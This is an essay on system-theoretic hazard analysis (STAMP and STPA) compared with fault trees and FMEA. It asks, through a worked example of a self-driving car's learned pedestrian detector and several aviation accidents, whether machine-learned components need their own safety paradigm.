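# System-level hazard analysis and machine-learned components: is a separate safety paradigm needed?

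## From component failures to unsafe control

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify how a system such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a car could cause serious harm, and to set requirements for its design and its operators. Nancy Leveson of MIT points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most of their tools are 50 to 70 years old. Those tools were developed for electromechanical equipment, where the usual problem was a broken part. Computers brought another kind of accident, in which the software does what its developers intended and people still die. Leveson developed a new theory of accidents and a new method of hazard analysis to deal with it. Cars and aircraft can now also contain components whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from conventional programming. Engineers disagree about whether hazard analysis can treat these components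 like any other software.

### Looking for the part that breaks

Two methods dominate the older tradition. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a single part, lists the ways it can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the system. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, calls both methods failure-based and illustrates FMEA with two amplifiers in parallel.

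Each amplifier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Judging from experience with the type, 90% of its failures are open circuits, 5% are short circuits and 5% are spread across 28 other modes. An open circuit in one amplifier does no harm, since the other carries on. A short in either one brings the whole system down, and the analysts cautiously assume the same of the 28 other modes. So only a tenth of each amplifier's failures count as fatal, which gives a system failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from each amplifier and 2 × 10⁻⁴ from the pair. If the analysts had assumed that every failure was fatal, their estimate would have been 2 × 10⁻³, ten times as high.

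Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. The analysis consisted of three trees, covering inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch. A tree consists of events joined by logic gates. An AND gate passes a fault upward only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate does so if any input occurs. Suppose event D occurs when part A and either B or C fail. The smallest combinations of failures that cause D, called minimal cut sets, are A with B and A with C. If each part fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others, each pair has a probability of one in a million, and adding the pairs gives about two in a million for D. A cut set with a single member deserves early attention because one fault is enough to cause the disaster.

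According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme put the odds of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that NASA stopped making such calculations. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Once engineers have found the weak parts, they strengthen them, duplicate them, or add barriers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on Leveson's newer method, illustrate this with a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and fragments hit whoever is nearby. Thicker metal and a barrier around the tank interrupt this chain at different points.

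This tradition does account for software and people. Stamatelatos and colleagues include human and software errors in fault trees alongside hardware failures, and they warn that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Leveson and Thomas object to multiplying the probabilities of these events. An event can be given a probability only if it happens more or less at random, as the wearing out of a valve does, but a program with a mistake in it makes that mistake every time the triggering conditions come up.

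### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

That objection rests on the distinction between reliability and safety, which Leveson sets out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. A component fails when it stops meeting its specification. Safety is the absence of accidents, regardless of how any part is specified.

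The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that an accident can happen without a component failure. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs were meant to signal touchdown, when the software had to cut the descent engines immediately. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced stray signals, which were not covered in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and switched the engines off about 40 metres above the surface. The legs had behaved normally and the software had met its requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the loss.

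A system can also be safe with unreliable parts. Old railway signals had a weight that returned the arm to the stop position if the cable snapped, so a broken cable only delayed trains. Sometimes safety and reliability conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

On this account, failure is relative to a requirement. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. She concludes that if nobody has specified or assumed any requirement for a part, nothing it does can count as a failure. This is more of a practical problem for neural networks than for brakes.

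Leveson and Thomas use two terms to discuss safety without going through the parts one by one. A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury or damage, or, depending on the stakeholders, a failed mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The two terms are separate because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, and probably can't control where the nearest town stands, but they can do a good deal to prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard they work on. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave component failures out of the definition of a hazard. In their terms, a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle is a hazard, and "brake failure" is one possible cause. An analyst who starts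 from the brakes can easily overlook the other causes.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), uses a control loop in place of the older methods' chain of failures. The loop has a controller, which may be a person, a computer or a whole organisation. The controller issues control actions, such as an order to open a valve, to the process it controls, and it receives feedback, such as a pressure reading. It also has a process model, which is the assumed current state of the process. This is a mental picture in a person and may be just the values of a few variables in software.

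Suppose the pressure in a reactor starts to rise. A sensor registers the change, the controller's process model changes from "normal" to "high", and the controller opens a relief valve. Any of these steps can go wrong even if no component has failed. The sensor may sit in a spot where the pressure stays low, or its reading may arrive late. The program may contain the wrong rule for what to do next, or the valve may take longer to act than the designers allowed for. The controller then gives a command that creates a hazard, withholds one that would have prevented it, or gives the right one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. Leveson calls these unsafe control actions.

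In her view, many accidents happen because a process model no longer matches the actual state of the system. The Mars lander's process model showed the spacecraft on the ground while it was still descending. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, left his mooring believing the car deck doors were shut.

Control loops are also layered. Air traffic controllers constrain pilots, a regulator constrains the air traffic service, and a legislature constrains the regulator. Each has its own feedback and its own process model, which may be out of date. The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system rather than to any one part. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a valve. An engineer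 can measure its reliability on a bench, but asking whether it is safe makes no sense without knowing what it is connected to. Likewise, a landing procedure may be safe in one aircraft and unsafe in another.

Making a system safe, then, means constraining how its parts behave together. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other, and the spacecraft's engines must stay on until it has landed. An engineer might enforce such a constraint with software, a mechanical interlock or a training course, and a government might enforce it with a law. The model still includes component failures as one of several reasons a constraint may not hold, so Leveson and Thomas regard the older view as a subset of theirs.

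STAMP is hard to refute as a theory because its notion of control is so wide that almost any accident, once it has happened, looks like inadequate control of something. Its practical value depends on whether analysts who use it find dangers they would otherwise have missed. Leveson built a hazard analysis on it for that purpose, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from losses and hazards, then uses the control structure to identify unsafe control actions and their causes.

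### Parts that nobody programmed

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A pedestrian detector in a car, for example, is typically a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers run the network on camera images in which people have already marked the pedestrians, compare its output with the marks, and let an algorithm adjust the weights to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the program can turn an image into a list of the places where there seem to be pedestrians.

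An autopilot trained by reinforcement learning learns from a score rather than from labelled examples. During training it flies a simulated aircraft, scoring higher for holding its altitude, for example, and much lower for crashing, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored better. The result, called a policy, turns measurements of speed, height and attitude into commands to the engine and the control surfaces. In the control loop, this autopilot is a controller, while the detector supplies feedback to one.

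Nobody wrote rules for the detector or the autopilot. The detector's file contains weights, with no line about legs or a person pushing a bicycle that a reviewer could read and judge inadequate. Developers therefore find errors by testing. They run the detector on images not used in its training and count the pedestrians it missed and the ones it reported that were not there, or they put the autopilot through thousands of simulated flights and count the crashes. Engineers test ordinary software too, but they can usually trace a wrong output to a line of code and correct it. The value of these counts also depends on which images or flights were tested. If the test images include few wheelchair users at night, a high score is poor evidence that the detector will recognize them.

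Machine-learned components do not fit neatly into the distinctions above. Leveson wrote in 2026 that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. A detector that misses a pedestrian is not doing what anyone intended, but it has not broken the way a valve breaks either. Its weights are the same as when the car left the factory, and the same image will generally produce the same miss. Whether the miss counts as a component failure depends on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement is to find every pedestrian, the detector has never met it, and very probably no rival on the market has either. If the requirement is to find 99 out of 100 pedestrians in a given set of test images, the detector can miss one on the road and still meet it.

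A defender of STAMP can answer that the model never needed the word "failure". On this view, a missed pedestrian is wrong feedback that makes the process model inaccurate, and the rest of the system must still keep the car from hitting people. Leveson's own brief remark on AI in the 2026 paper is about the people who supervise automated plants, whose job she expects it to make harder. Others have begun to apply her method to learned components. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, keeps her steps but reinterprets them, because they map less clearly onto a trained policy than onto engineered components. Researchers dispute how much reinterpretation it takes before the result is a different method. Does a learned component need its own safety paradigm, with its own analysis, kind of evidence and perhaps standards, or can the system keep it in check like any other component?

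## How STPA works on a car with a learned pedestrian detector

An invented example can show how far STPA gets with a learned component without adaptation. A car drives itself through a town at 50 km/h with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. Ten times a second, a neural network (the detector) reports the position of each pedestrian it finds in the camera image. A conventionally programmed braking controller uses these reports to decide when to brake. The analysis follows the four steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the causal scenarios behind them.

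Most of the example depends on how far the car travels between the controller's brake command and a full stop. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second. Suppose the brakes take hold 0.3 s after the command, by which time the car has gone 4.2 m, and then slow it at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which here is 12.1 m. The total is 16.2 m (the rounded parts add up to 16.3). A real design would also have to allow for the controller's computing time and a gap between the bumper and the pedestrian.

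### Purpose: losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of tutorial slides, starts his own car example with death or serious injury and damage to the car or to objects outside it. Those two losses will do here. The hazards come next, and two are enough:

- H-1: The car is closer to a pedestrian in its path than the distance it needs to stop.
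- H-2: The car slows so sharply that the vehicle behind cannot avoid hitting it.

H-1 depends on the car's speed, and at 50 km/h it begins at 16.2 m. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022), which applies STPA to an automatic emergency brake, calls the corresponding hazard an "unsafe headway distance". Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't specify the condition designers have to prevent.

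Analysts turn a hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H-1 becomes the constraint that the car must keep at least its stopping distance from any pedestrian in its path. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for the case where the hazard has already occurred. Here, such a constraint would require the car to brake as hard as possible even if it can no longer stop in time.

The analysis can already produce a requirement unrelated to the detector. Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. Even a perfect detector could not have reported her at 16.2 m, because the van was hiding her. The car can stop within 10 m only from about 37 km/h or less, so it has to pass parked vans more slowly.

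Analysts can overlook the simple check of whether a machine detects people from far enough away to stop in time. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, analyses a driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site at up to 30 km/h. Its safety sensors detect a person at 4 m at most, but it needs about 15 m to stop from top speed on dry asphalt. Berger assumes that the machine can stop within its observation distance, and leaves its safety functions out of the analysis. That assumption would be false at top speed if the machine had to rely on the 4 m sensors. The machine also carries lidar and radar, which may reach further, but Berger gives no range for them.

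### The control structure

The diagram for the invented car has three levels, with the supervisor at the top, the braking controller in the middle, and the brakes and the moving car at the bottom. The supervisor can switch automatic braking on or off and can press the pedal, which bypasses the controller. The controller sends brake commands down and receives wheel speed, the state of the brakes and the positions of pedestrians from below.

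Leveson and Thomas start from each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The braking controller has to brake in time for pedestrians, so its process model must contain their positions, the car's speed and the state of the brakes, and each of these needs a source. The supervisor has to step in if the controller does not brake, so he needs to know whether it is going to. In the invented car, a dashboard light shows that automatic braking is on, but nothing shows whether the detector has reported the woman at the kerb. The analysts can see this gap as soon as they draw the diagram.

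The detector hardly appears in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas want each arrow labelled with the information it carries rather than the device that supplies it, and they leave sensors out until the fourth step. The arrow is labelled "pedestrian positions", and the label would be the same if the positions came from a radar. Engineers can therefore begin before anyone has chosen a detector. They also don't have to assume the detector is reliable, since an arrow means only that a channel exists, and the reports it carries may be late, wrong or missing. Berger finds it impractical to redraw the diagram as late as the fourth step and would add any important sensors at this stage.

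### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts check each command in the diagram for every type of unsafe control action. For the brake command, with the car at 50 km/h on a dry road, they might write the following.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller has commanded no braking by the time a pedestrian in the path is 16.2 m ahead [H-1] | It must command full braking by the time a pedestrian in the path is 16.2 m ahead |
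| Given | The controller commands full braking when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind [H-2] | It must not command full braking when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind |
| Mistimed | The controller commands braking 0.2 s after a pedestrian in the path has come within 16.2 m [H-1] | No delay in the controller may carry the command past the 16.2 m point |
| Held too briefly | The controller releases the brakes after 1 s while the pedestrian is still in the path [H-1] | It must keep braking until the car has stopped or the path is clear |

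If the braking command comes just 0.2 s late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. If the controller brakes on time but releases the brakes after one second, the car is still doing 21 km/h with 2.2 m left. If it brakes on time but at half strength, the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. Leveson and Thomas count this last case as a variety of the "given" type, because the controller gives the right command with the wrong force.

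The supervisor might prevent any of these collisions by pressing the pedal, but the analysts still keep all four entries because STPA is a worst-case method and a safeguard may not work when needed.

Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, and Thomas adds that a complete set of unsafe control actions fully bounds the safe behaviour. Completeness is plausible for the types, because a command can hardly go wrong in a fifth way. It does not extend to the contexts, which the analysts have to think of themselves. They will probably think of a child running after a ball, but they are less likely to think of a particular pattern on a coat, which could be the context that matters for a learned detector.

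The contexts must also describe the true situation. Leveson and Thomas warn against putting the controller's beliefs into an unsafe control action, because a wrong process model is a cause, and causes belong in the fourth step. Gautham and colleagues make this mistake in the first entry of their table, where the emergency brake gives no braking signal when an object is approaching and the brake *detects* an imminent collision. The constraint they derive from it has the same condition, so a car that hits a pedestrian its sensors missed still complies. Other entries in their table refer to the actual distance and would cover this case, but an analyst who wrote every entry in terms of what the brake detects would never consider what happens when the detector misses someone.

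### Causal scenarios and their constraints

The fourth step works back from the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas ask why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, and why a safe command would not have its effect. They expect a connected account, because a bare list of causes such as "sensor failure" would take the analyst back to examining one part at a time, as in FMEA. Berger finds the handbook rather vague on this step and replaces its second question with a set of questions for each element of the diagram. Most of the resulting scenarios are still single causes, such as "Tag is not worn by person", so better questions don't solve the problem by themselves.

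#### The detector misses her

A woman in a long dark coat crosses the road at dusk. The detector reports no pedestrian, so the controller's process model shows a clear path and the controller does not brake.

Leveson and Thomas also require the analysts to explain any missing feedback. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage because no touchdown signal has arrived. The wheels may be skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly, or a filter may be delaying the speed signal, and an engineer can address either cause.

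Some explanations for the missed woman are of the same kind, such as low sun dazzling the camera or a dirty lens. But the network may also have found no pedestrian in a clear image. The analysts can guess that the training images contained few people in long coats at dusk, but the handbook's prompts, which cover things like sensor faults, delays and wrong configuration, give them no way to check. Some researchers have extended the method for this purpose. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) tries one such extension on a learned emergency brake.

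Without such an extension, the analysts can still write the constraint that the detector must report every pedestrian in the car's path by the time she is 16.2 m away. They might add that the car must slow down at dusk, or that it must not rely on a single source for pedestrian positions. The last constraint leaves the choice of a second source open, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, because naming a device too early may rule out a better solution.

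#### The controller discards her

This time the detector reports the woman at 16.2 m. But the controller brakes only after three reports in a row, because its programmers wanted to avoid braking for shadows. The third report comes 0.2 s after the first, when she is 13.4 m away, and the car hits her at 24 km/h. If the detector misses her in the third image, the controller discards her track, its running record of where she has been, and starts counting again, which delays braking further.

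No component has failed. The detector was on time, and the rule works as its programmers intended. Two constraints follow. The first is that one missed image must not erase a pedestrian from the process model. The second is that either the controller must brake on the first report, or the detector must deliver that report by 19.0 m instead of 16.2 m, to make up for the 2.8 m the car covers while the controller waits.

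The choice between them affects the other hazard. A controller that brakes on the first report will also brake for a shadow that the detector mistakes for a person, and a van following close behind may hit the car. So the detector gets a second requirement, that it must not report pedestrians who are not there. Developers can usually make a detector miss fewer people by letting it report doubtful cases, but then it also reports more shadows as people. The two requirements conflict, and the four steps don't specify how to balance them.

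#### The brakes do not respond

The detector reports the woman and the controller commands full braking at 16.2 m, but the car does not brake because a technician switched automatic braking off to test the camera and forgot to switch it back on. The constraints are that the car must not drive itself while automatic braking is off, and that the controller and the supervisor must both be told when it is switched off.

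Other computers can also defeat a correct command. Gautham and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake worked but sent a faulty status signal to the speed controller, which therefore kept applying the accelerator during braking. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the 2.4 m needed for safety. A monitor on the brake controller detected the fault well before that. The monitors on the speed controller and the network did not, because nothing was wrong in the parts they monitored. The experiment supports using the causal scenarios to decide where to place monitors, at least for faults that the researchers injected themselves. The two scenarios in their paper concern signals between computers, and neither involves a sensor that misses a pedestrian.

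Finally, the car may fail to stop in time on a slippery road even if its brakes work. On a wet surface that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 24.1 m to brake, plus the 4.2 m it travels during the delay, or 28.3 m in all. The controller must calculate its braking point from the actual grip, and the detector must then report pedestrians from further away.

#### The supervisor expects the car to brake

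The supervisor's unsafe control action is not pressing the pedal. In the scenario he sees the woman, but the car has braked for every pedestrian so far and the dashboard light is on, so he assumes it will brake for her.

Suppose the supervisor needs one second to notice that the car hasn't braked and to get his foot to the pedal. If he starts reacting at 16.2 m, the controller's deadline, the woman is 2.3 m away when he presses it. The car travels another 4.2 m before the brakes take hold, so it hits her at 50 km/h. To stop in time, he would have to start reacting when she is 30.1 m away, a full second before the deadline. A more attentive supervisor would not solve this, because a car working properly has no reason to brake yet at that distance. If the designers want to rely on him, the detector has to report the woman by 30.1 m, and the car has to show him by then whether it has registered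 her. Otherwise they must not count him as a safeguard against late braking.

### A requirement without evidence

Suppose the designers decide that the controller will brake on the first report, that they will not rely on the supervisor, and that the car will drive itself at 50 km/h only on dry roads. The detector must then report all pedestrians in the path before the car is within 16.2 m of them. This requirement is useful because the usual score on test images is a poor guide to whether a detector finds pedestrians early enough for this car. An engineer who changes the tyres or the controller's rule for confirming reports can also trace the requirement back to the hazard and work out the new distance.

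The analysis provides no evidence that the detector meets the requirement. The analysts could have completed all four steps before anyone had trained it, and they would have reached the same 16.2 m whether the detector was good or bad. Thomas lists test cases and assumptions that need validation among the outputs of STPA, which is fair. Engineers can learn from the analysis that they should test the detector on people in dark coats at dusk, and at what distance, but someone still has to collect the images and run the test.

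Engineers can inspect and rewrite the controller's rule for discarding tracks, but for the detector they depend on tests and have to decide which situations to test. Berger has a milder form of this difficulty when turning scenarios into requirements. For a failure in the work machine's automated decisions, the requirement is that engineers check its algorithm "precisely and for all possible scenarios". Berger explains that the requirements lack detail because the case is imaginary and the team had no technical experts. More expertise would improve most of them but would hardly help with this one, because nobody can list all the scenarios a machine may encounter around people.

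The requirement covers "every pedestrian" because Leveson and Thomas want safety requirements to be functional rather than probabilistic, but it probably can't be met. Deciding how many misses would be tolerable involves probabilities, and some engineers make that question the starting point of a separate safety discipline for perception.

The remaining work can be considerable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians on country roads. The system has a learned component and exists only in a simulator. To argue that this one component is safe, the system's developers followed a procedure called AMLAS, which requires 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence.

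## The view that system analysis makes learned components ordinary

The analysts of the invented car could write a requirement for its pedestrian detector without knowing that it was a neural network. An engineer who doubts that learned components need a safety paradigm of their own can build an argument on this:

1. Losses result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour.
2. A command is unsafe because of the context in which a controller gives it, whatever computed it.
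3. Analysts can therefore work out hazards and constraints without looking inside the controller.
4. Designers can enforce those constraints through the rest of the system.
5. A learned component therefore needs no separate safety paradigm.

This argument is a reconstruction. Leveson and Thomas developed the ideas in the first four steps, and Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied them to AI, but none of the three takes the fifth step in the writings discussed here. Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) come closest in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University that teaches students to regard machine-learned models as unreliable components and to anticipate their mistakes with STPA and fault trees. That is practical advice for software engineers, and it doesn't commit Kaestner and Vasilescu to the view that a learned component needs nothing else.

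### Automation that followed its rules

The best support for the argument comes from accidents that involved no machine learning. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. Air traffic control had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilot approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the right main wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left ones nine seconds later, at 1,525 m.

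During those nine seconds the aircraft covered more than a quarter of the runway without its thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward, or its spoilers, wing panels that help it slow down. The reversers could deploy only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main legs. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed, and took effect about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

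The rule about the shock absorbers was meant to keep the reversers from deploying in the air. Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), describe the accident as a conflict between two controllers. In the pilots' process model the aircraft was on the ground, but in the software's it was in the air, so the software ignored the command for reverse thrust. Leveson simplifies the accident by writing that the pilots could not activate the reversers, which in fact came on late. Her main point still holds, because the software followed its rule and the rule was wrong for a landing on one leg.

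The second case is less clear-cut. On 19 September 2008, the tyres of a Learjet 60 business jet burst during take-off from Columbia, South Carolina, and the captain tried to stop. Lacagnina reports in *Thrust into an Overrun* (2010) that tyre debris disabled sensors and the engines then produced forward thrust, although the crew had selected reverse. Four of the six people on board died. Thomas explains in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2020) that the computer's process model showed the aircraft in flight and that the control system "operated exactly as designed".

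That is true of the computer but not of the aircraft. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff, Global Exec Aviation, Bombardier Learjet 60, N999LJ* (2010), by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, gives two probable causes. The operator had let the tyres become severely underinflated, and the captain abandoned the take-off after V1, the speed past which she had been trained to continue. The design of the reversers contributed to the accident's severity. An analyst using the older method of looking for parts that could break could have found many.

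The accident still supports the systems view because the pilots received inadequate feedback. The NTSB asked for reverse levers that match the actual position of the reversers, and for sounds or lights that alert the crew when the reversers stow themselves. It also criticised Learjet's safety analysis, and the regulator's review of it, for not leading to a corrected design after a similar accident in 2001. The hazard had been known for seven years, but nobody had enforced a constraint against it.

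In another lecture, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson describes a Tu-204 airliner's landing at Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed the reversers were opening as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

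Conventional software can also be dangerous without being broken, so learned components are not unusual in this respect. Engineers have long dealt with this problem, and STPA is one of the methods they use.

### The same command from any controller

Thomas divides an unsafe control action into four parts: the controller, its type, the command and the context. In one of his examples, a computer shifts a car into park while the car is moving, and the matching constraint is that the computer must not do this. He also writes the example with a driver in place of the computer, and nothing else changes. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, makes the same point about a pilot who does not recognise a stall, a driver who does not see a pedestrian and a weapons controller who mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. She notes that each could be a person, a computer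 or a combination.

Thomas's account of American Airlines Flight 191 shows that the safety of a command depends on its context. The DC-10 lost its left engine during take-off, and the pilot followed the standard procedure by slowing to 153 knots, a speed at which the aircraft could normally climb safely. But the departing engine had damaged hydraulic lines, and the slats on the left wing, which help it produce lift at low speed, had retracted. This raised the wing's stall speed from 124 knots to 159. The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. The engine had also powered the captain's stall warning and the light that would have shown the slats out of position, so neither worked. The fatal command came from a person who was following the manual.

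Thomas's formal version, which Leveson reproduces in her undated lecture, makes explicit that the kind of controller is irrelevant. HP(*h*, *ca*, *c*) is true if giving command *ca* in context *c* causes hazard *h*. HNP(*h*, *ca*, *c*) is true if *not* giving it does. Neither expression includes a term for who or what computes the command. Thomas then requires that there always be a safe choice, meaning that no command and context make HP(*h*₁, *ca*, *c*) and HNP(*h*₂, *ca*, *c*) both true, for any hazards *h*₁ and *h*₂.

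The invented car fails this check. When a pedestrian is 16.2 m ahead and a van is close behind, full braking may cause a collision with the van, and not braking means hitting the pedestrian. The designers can therefore tell, without knowing anything about the detector, that they have to keep the car out of that context, for example by making it slow down gently whenever another vehicle follows too closely.

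The same holds for the A320. Its designers could have trained a neural network to judge from sensor readings whether the aircraft had landed, instead of writing a rule about shock absorbers. The unsafe control action would still be withholding reverse thrust after touchdown, and the constraint would be the same.

Only the first three steps of STPA are independent of the controller's inner workings. In the fourth, the search for causes, the analyst has to look inside the controller. Thomas's diagram for this step includes a box for the control algorithm, with prompts about flaws in its creation and about incorrect modification or adaptation. This is easy for the shock-absorber rule, since anyone who reads it can ask when an aircraft might roll along on one leg. A trained network has no such rule to read, so some researchers think the analysis has to continue into the training.

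### Enforcing constraints from outside

The fourth step of the argument is that design can remove the need to trust the software. One of Leveson's constraints is that power must never be on while an access door is open. A switch on the door can enforce that whatever the software commands.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the same approach to AI. He considers it dangerous to rely on training to build in every safety constraint, and argues that developers should expect models to fail and examine the safeguards that take over when they do. Discussing a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the road, he gives the designers two options. They can make sure that the vision system detects predictable situations like this one, or they can restrict its use to situations where its errors cannot lead to a hazard. The second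 option fits the argument because it prevents the hazard without requiring the model to stop making errors.

That advice is much harder to follow on a public road than behind a fence. The door switch works because it senses the dangerous state directly and simply. A safeguard against hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which requires some form of perception that can itself be wrong. A second network trained on similar images may miss the same woman in the same dark coat. This is one reason some engineers treat perception errors as a separate safety problem.

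In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, an October 2023 article on the MIT group's publication list, Leveson and Thomas also consider redundancy of limited use for software, and they want to keep people involved instead. They think full autonomy is a reasonable goal for many relatively simple systems, but that taking human ingenuity out of complex ones will lead to disaster. However, people can only act as a safeguard if the design gives them enough time, which the invented car's design did not.

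The step is therefore sound where a simple device can detect the hazard without relying on the learned component, but doubtful elsewhere. Flight tests of aircraft flown by neural networks show how well it works in a relatively favourable case.

### Ordinary by whose standards?

In her lectures, Leveson calls for a paradigm change in safety engineering, from treating safety as a reliability problem, in which engineers prevent failures, to treating it as a control problem, in which they enforce constraints on behaviour. She thinks that engineers cannot extend the older methods to today's systems, because the methods' assumptions no longer fit. She would not accept the conventional approach of adding "detector fails" as a row in an FMEA table. Kaestner and Vasilescu's course, which teaches fault trees alongside STPA, also mixes methods that she wants to keep separate. Learned components are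 therefore ordinary, if at all, only for engineers who have already adopted STAMP.

Leveson's objection to the older methods may also apply to her own, because STAMP, or the practice built on it, may rest on assumptions that learned components break. One possible example is in the 2020 article, where she writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years came from incorrect implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. In her account the fault was always in the requirements, so she advises engineers to concentrate on them.

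That pattern is plausible for conventional software, because once someone has specified that a car must brake by 16.2 m, a competent programmer can write the code. But when the detector misses the woman in the dark coat, the requirement was right and the implementation failed to meet it.

A defender of Leveson's generalisation can reply that the requirement was flawed, because the designers should have asked only for what a network can deliver and built the rest of the car to cope with its misses. This reply preserves the generalisation, but it requires the designers to know what the network can deliver, including in conditions they did not test.

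### Three claims in one conclusion

"No separate paradigm" can mean that the same hazard analysis applies, that engineers need no new kind of evidence about the component, or that they need no new standard. The argument supports these claims to very different degrees.

#### The analysis claim

The first three steps support the claim that the same hazard analysis applies, subject to the difficulty with causal scenarios. Dobbe's chapter and *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which examines how readily STPA can be applied to AI systems, also support the claim. *From Silos to Systems* credits STPA with letting analysts map complicated social and technical systems and with starting from losses that stakeholders care about, which need not be physical.

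Dobbe applies system analysis to a loss that involved no machinery, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. He checks that system against four things a controller needs: a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to affect the process, adequate information about it and a model of it. In his reading, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. This analysis is persuasive, but Dobbe made it after the harm had come to light, when the right constraints were much easier to name.

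Dobbe warns that it would be "naive to conclude" that these strategies can be applied straightforwardly to AI, because the flexibility of AI systems and the ways they fail complicate the design of process models and control structures. He calls large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, unsafe by design, because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. He sees helping people decide when not to use AI as an important use of the analysis.

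Leveson is also cautious and doesn't regard the matter as settled. Her 2024 slides list extending STPA to technologies such as machine learning under new research. The MIT group has published little on AI since then. The closest item on its list is a January 2025 paper, co-written by Leveson and Thomas, on drones that take off and land vertically. It applies STPA to a vision system that looks for printed markers, a far narrower task than finding pedestrians on a street.

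#### The evidence claim

The argument gives much less support to the claim that engineers need no new kind of evidence about the component, and only its fourth step helps. If a safeguard prevents the hazard regardless of what the learned component does, the designers need evidence about the safeguard and little about the component. Otherwise they still have to show that the component meets the requirement the analysis assigned to it. Leveson and Thomas ask in their 2023 article how anyone will assure that AI software implements its safety requirements, but leave the question open.

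Leveson argued in 2020 that testing cannot establish safety because there are far too many possible inputs and states. She cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ states for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Defenders of treating learned components as ordinary can point out that this applies to conventional software too, so engineers have always managed with incomplete tests. But engineers could also find a flaw like the one in the A320's rule by studying the rule at a desk, which they cannot do with a trained network.

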